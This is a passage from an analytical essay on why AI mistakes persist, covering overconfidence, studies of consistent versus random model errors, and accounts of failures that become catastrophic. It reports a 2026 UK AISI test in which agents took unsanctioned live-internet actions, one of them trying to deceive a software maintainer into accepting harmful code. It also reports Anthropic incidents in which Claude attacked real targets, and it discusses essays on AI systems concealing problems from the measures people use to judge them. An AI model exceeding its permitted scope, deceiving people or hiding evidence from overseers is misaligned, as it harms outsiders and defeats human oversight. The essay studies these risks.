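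A stronger reason is that people give a system more tasks, and harder ones, when it performs better. Suppose a system fails at 1 task in 100 and its owner gives it 1,000 tasks a year, so it fails ten times. Its successor fails at only 1 in 1,000, so the owner gives it 20,000 tasks a year, and it fails twenty times. If the new tasks also have higher stakes, the harm grows faster than the number of failures. The owner could keep the better system on the old tasks and see about one failure a year, but people usually want a more capable system to do more with it.

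The claim about judging one's own limits has the most experimental support. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, AI agents that reviewed finished software repairs could barely tell the good ones from the bad.

Together these reasons make continued mistakes very likely, but the mistakes won't necessarily be disastrous, because most mistakes do little harm and somebody notices them. To be disastrous, mistakes have to occur where the stakes are high and feedback is missing.

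### Reasons to expect overconfidence to disappear

The opposing argument is that an agent capable enough to threaten the whole world would notice its general overconfidence after a few errors and correct it. To pose such a threat, the agent would have to succeed at a long series of difficult tasks, which it could hardly do without learning from its mistakes. Overconfidence would be an easy mistake to correct, because the agent would only have to lower its confidence estimates.

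But an agent learns only from the errors it discovers. The argument therefore seems to require feedback, which is missing in these cases. The lender that never lends to taxi drivers can be extremely intelligent and still get no evidence that its estimate for them is wrong.

A defender can reasonably reply that the agent can learn about its overconfidence from areas where it does get feedback. Suppose it checks the claims it makes with 99.95% confidence and finds that only 99% of them are true. It then lowers its confidence in such claims to 99%, even in areas where it can't check them. In the earlier stakes calculation, where a mistake did 1,000 times as much harm as a success did good, 99% is too low to justify acting. The agent therefore holds back, and may avoid a disaster in an area where it has never received feedback.

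This general correction works less well when the stakes are lower but still serious. If a mistake loses 10 units and a success gains 1, the agent will act whenever it puts the chance of error below 1 in 11, so it acts at 99% confidence. If it is right only 60% of the time in that area, it loses an average of 3.4 units per action.

A capable agent would sometimes look for feedback by collecting cases with known answers and testing itself on them. But it must first suspect that something is wrong and consider the answer worth the effort, which the overconfident robot in the off-switch game did not. In some areas, the true answers are also too expensive to obtain.

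Even if agents that could take over the world can manage their own overconfidence, less capable agents will act before them. One of these might do serious damage, for example by helping to build a more powerful system that it wrongly believes will be safe. People also don't always make simple fixes. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined reward guessing, although adding a penalty for wrong answers is easy.

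The argument that more capable systems will fail this way less often is convincing for general overconfidence, which would show up in almost any kind of work. It is much weaker for a specific false belief in an area where nobody checks, and some of its defenders accept this limit.

### Consistent and random mistakes

Measurements can help by showing what kind of mistakes AI models make as they improve. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg, and three systems each recommend a dose many times:

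| System | Recommended dose | Consistent part | Random part | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 12 mg | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| B | 8 or 12 mg, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| C | 11 or 13 mg, equally often | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |

The total error, which is the average squared distance from the right dose, is the sum of a consistent part and a random part. The consistent part, which statisticians call squared bias, is the squared distance between the system's average answer and the right one. The random part, or variance, measures how much the answers differ from one another. A nurse who asks B twice will often get two different answers and realize something is wrong, but A will give the same wrong answer every time.

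*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applied this split to AI models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. It generally ran each question or task at least 30 times. In all its tests, the random share of the error rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Longer reasoning often means a harder question, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a clearly higher random share, though they were about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning makes AI models erratic, because on some questions a long argument may be able to make more answers plausible than a short one can. When the researchers gave the AI models a larger allowance for reasoning, accuracy improved, and the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

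The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their mistakes on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the random share of their error stayed the same or rose, but this trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward a target. As these networks grew, the consistent part of their error fell faster than the random part.

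Averaging several answers reduced the random part of the error in proportion to the number of answers and left the consistent part unchanged. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't undo one attempt before making the next. They conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

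The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a high random share of error doesn't show how large or dangerous the errors are. Suppose system C's consistent part falls from 4 to 0.1 and its random part falls from 1 to 0.4. The total error falls to a tenth of its original size, but the random share rises from 20% to 80%. The post also argues that the smaller networks in the artificial task made consistent mistakes because they lacked ability, so those mistakes reveal little about AI models with wrong aims.

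One co-author replied that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. Another co-author, Sohl-Dickstein, apologized for sloppiness in the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He considers the link between task length and incoherence extremely robust, and he expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He also says two of three comparisons show that more intelligent systems make less consistent errors. These are the artificial task and a survey in which people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by how intelligent or coherent they seemed. Neither measures the mistakes of a working language model, so the claim about size is much weaker than the one about length.

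The split also doesn't separate wrong aims from wrong beliefs. Hägele and colleagues associate consistent errors with misalignment, but a fixed false belief produces them too. The radar at Thule, for example, would have made the same mistake every time the moon rose in the same place. Mistakes that every attempt repeats would be the hardest to find, so a larger random share might even make mistakes easier to find, because disagreement between attempts is a form of feedback.

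Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks were fairly close to what people wanted. But they worry that where an objective is badly specified, the resulting error would remain as AI models improve, and would come to dominate as their other errors shrink.

### The UK test of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recorded a more serious kind of failure in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a security exercise 122 times with seven AI models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations:

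| AI model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the attempt the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

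Mythos 5 behaved this way in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often it does so in general. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The conditions were also unusual, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

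AISI can't say when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they thought they were in a fictional scenario, and describes its evidence so far as mixed. Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI, was more confident, saying in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested* that Mythos 5 had acted with apparent awareness that its target was a real person.

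At least one false belief played a part. In some runs, a fault in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the information they needed, so correcting the instructions would not have prevented all of these actions. AISI says it had not specifically told the agent not to use the internet in this way or deceive people, but OpenAI said the instructions had forbidden the internet use involved in both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions.

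The testers had an outdated model of the situation too. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier AI models, and it admits it didn't revisit this judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. It stopped all the runs within about an hour of the discovery.

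This supports the argument about harder tasks. Even if each new AI model understands the world better, people may understand the model less accurately, because precautions that suited the previous model no longer fit. The test can't show whether more capable models fail more often at a given task, since AISI's public account doesn't name five of the seven models or rank the seven by ability. In Anthropic's own incidents, only the newest model stopped, which suggests improvement, though on very little evidence.

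### How missed feedback could become catastrophic

In these incidents, people outside the system eventually noticed what had happened. Two influential essays describe how that might stop being true.

The first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a society that uses AI to become very good at getting what it can measure. Suppose a city asks AI systems to reduce reported crime. At first they prevent crime, but later they find it easier to discourage people from reporting it. The figures keep improving, and any system the city uses to check the results relies on the same figures.

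Christiano's argument needs several steps:

1. AI improves people's ability to pursue measurable goals faster than their ability to pursue other goals.
2. Under heavy optimization, the measures stop matching what people want.
3. AI systems influence the evidence that people use to judge the results.
4. People lose the ability to change course before they understand what has gone wrong.

The theory of proxies described earlier only partly supports the second step, because optimizing a proxy gives worse results than a random choice only if the proxy's errors depend on the goal. The third step, hiding problems, creates that dependence, which is why the argument is so troubling. The worse the true situation is, the more a system can raise its score by concealing it, so the largest errors in the measure may occur in the worst cases.

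In the discussion below the essay, Christiano explains that these systems need not do anything obviously violent. He imagines developers training a system to take actions that would lead to videos people rate as acceptable. Such a system might avoid killing anyone, but the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the problem would lie in facts too complicated for people to understand.

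Carl Shulman replied that this halfway state would be unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as manipulation by click-maximizing social media. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose almost all control. The first outcome is plausible for harms that people already know about, such as this manipulation. But to build better-aligned AI, people have to be able to tell that it is better, and according to step 3 they may have lost reliable evidence of this.

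Christiano thought it most likely that people would avoid catastrophe. He expected most attempts to corrupt the evidence to pass through stages where a weaker AI could detect hints of the problem, though he thought this protection would eventually fail. He also agreed that the period he described might last only about a year before AI systems took over. Wei Dai objected that a vivid story can make readers forget the many other ways AI could go wrong. That is a fair warning about how to use the essay, but it does not refute its argument.

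John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that most of the danger from AI lies in worlds where engineers cannot make it safe in the usual way, by building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If that process works for AI, people will probably correct dangerous faults before they cause a catastrophe. The process can fail, for example, when problems stay hidden from the people who would fix them.

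Fixing visible faults can make this problem worse. Suppose an AI system has 100 faults, of which testers can see 80. If the developers fix all 80, the system is safer, but it still has 20 faults that testers can't see. Because testers find no more faults, people may trust the system with work for which 20 are far too many. If the developers instead train the system until testers stop reporting faults, some of the 80 may remain and just be harder to see.

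Researchers can use this argument to decide which possibilities deserve attention, but not to estimate how likely they are. To cause a catastrophe, hidden faults also have to be serious enough and stay hidden until it is too late. Outside checks, such as Wong and colleagues' study of the Epic sepsis program, can uncover hidden faults and restore the process Wentworth describes. Such checks become harder if AI systems also produce the records, or if the first serious failure leaves nobody able to respond.

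Neither argument assumes that the AI system starts out with a hidden plan. More capability could make both problems worse, because a more capable system is better at raising a measured score by any available means, including concealment. Such a system could also help people find problems, provided they can check its reports.

### Whether a false belief counts as misalignment

"Misalignment" can be used broadly to include failures caused by false beliefs, or narrowly to mean only wrong aims. The narrower use matters when people explain an incident, because it separates a system that was misinformed from one that would have done the same thing with accurate information.

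In July, Anthropic called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, using the narrower sense of alignment. It said that it saw no evidence of Claude pursuing a goal of its own, and that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation. For example, an attack that is a legitimate exercise against a simulated company is a break-in against a real one.

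The Thing of Things post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* warns against mistaking the effects of bad training for a lack of ability. In its example, a military drone shoots a child. The drone may have aimed badly, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians didn't. The post also classifies hallucination as misalignment, because training rewards guessing.

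The hat example is ambiguous, because the drone might have learned the wrong goal, "shoot people in hats", or it might have the right goal but falsely believe that everyone in a hat is a soldier. It shoots the child in either case. Correcting the belief would show which explanation is true, because the drone would then hold its fire only if it had the right goal. A commenter on the post objected that if every deviation from ideal behaviour counts as misalignment, the word covers ordinary software bugs and no longer identifies a new kind of risk.

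In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) uses "genie behavior" for unsanctioned actions like those in the UK test. The term is useful while the evidence is mixed because it describes what the agents did without implying what they believed.

The cause of the failure matters more than what we call it, because it affects how to fix the problem and whether more capable models will repeat it. If Claude attacked real companies only because it thought they were simulated, accurate instructions and a closed internet connection would solve most of the problem, and models that understand their surroundings better should do less harm. If instead training had taught it to complete the task regardless of who got hurt, better understanding would not make it stop, and greater capability would make it more dangerous. Closing the connection would still protect outsiders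 during tests, but the model could behave the same way wherever it was used next.

Anthropic's July explanation, that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, may be wrong. In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of the three incidents and a fourth one, and noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the assessment contradicts this explanation. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The assessment doesn't cover the UK test, which Anthropic plans to examine separately. For each run, the investigators will have to work out whether Claude would have stopped if it had known the target was real.
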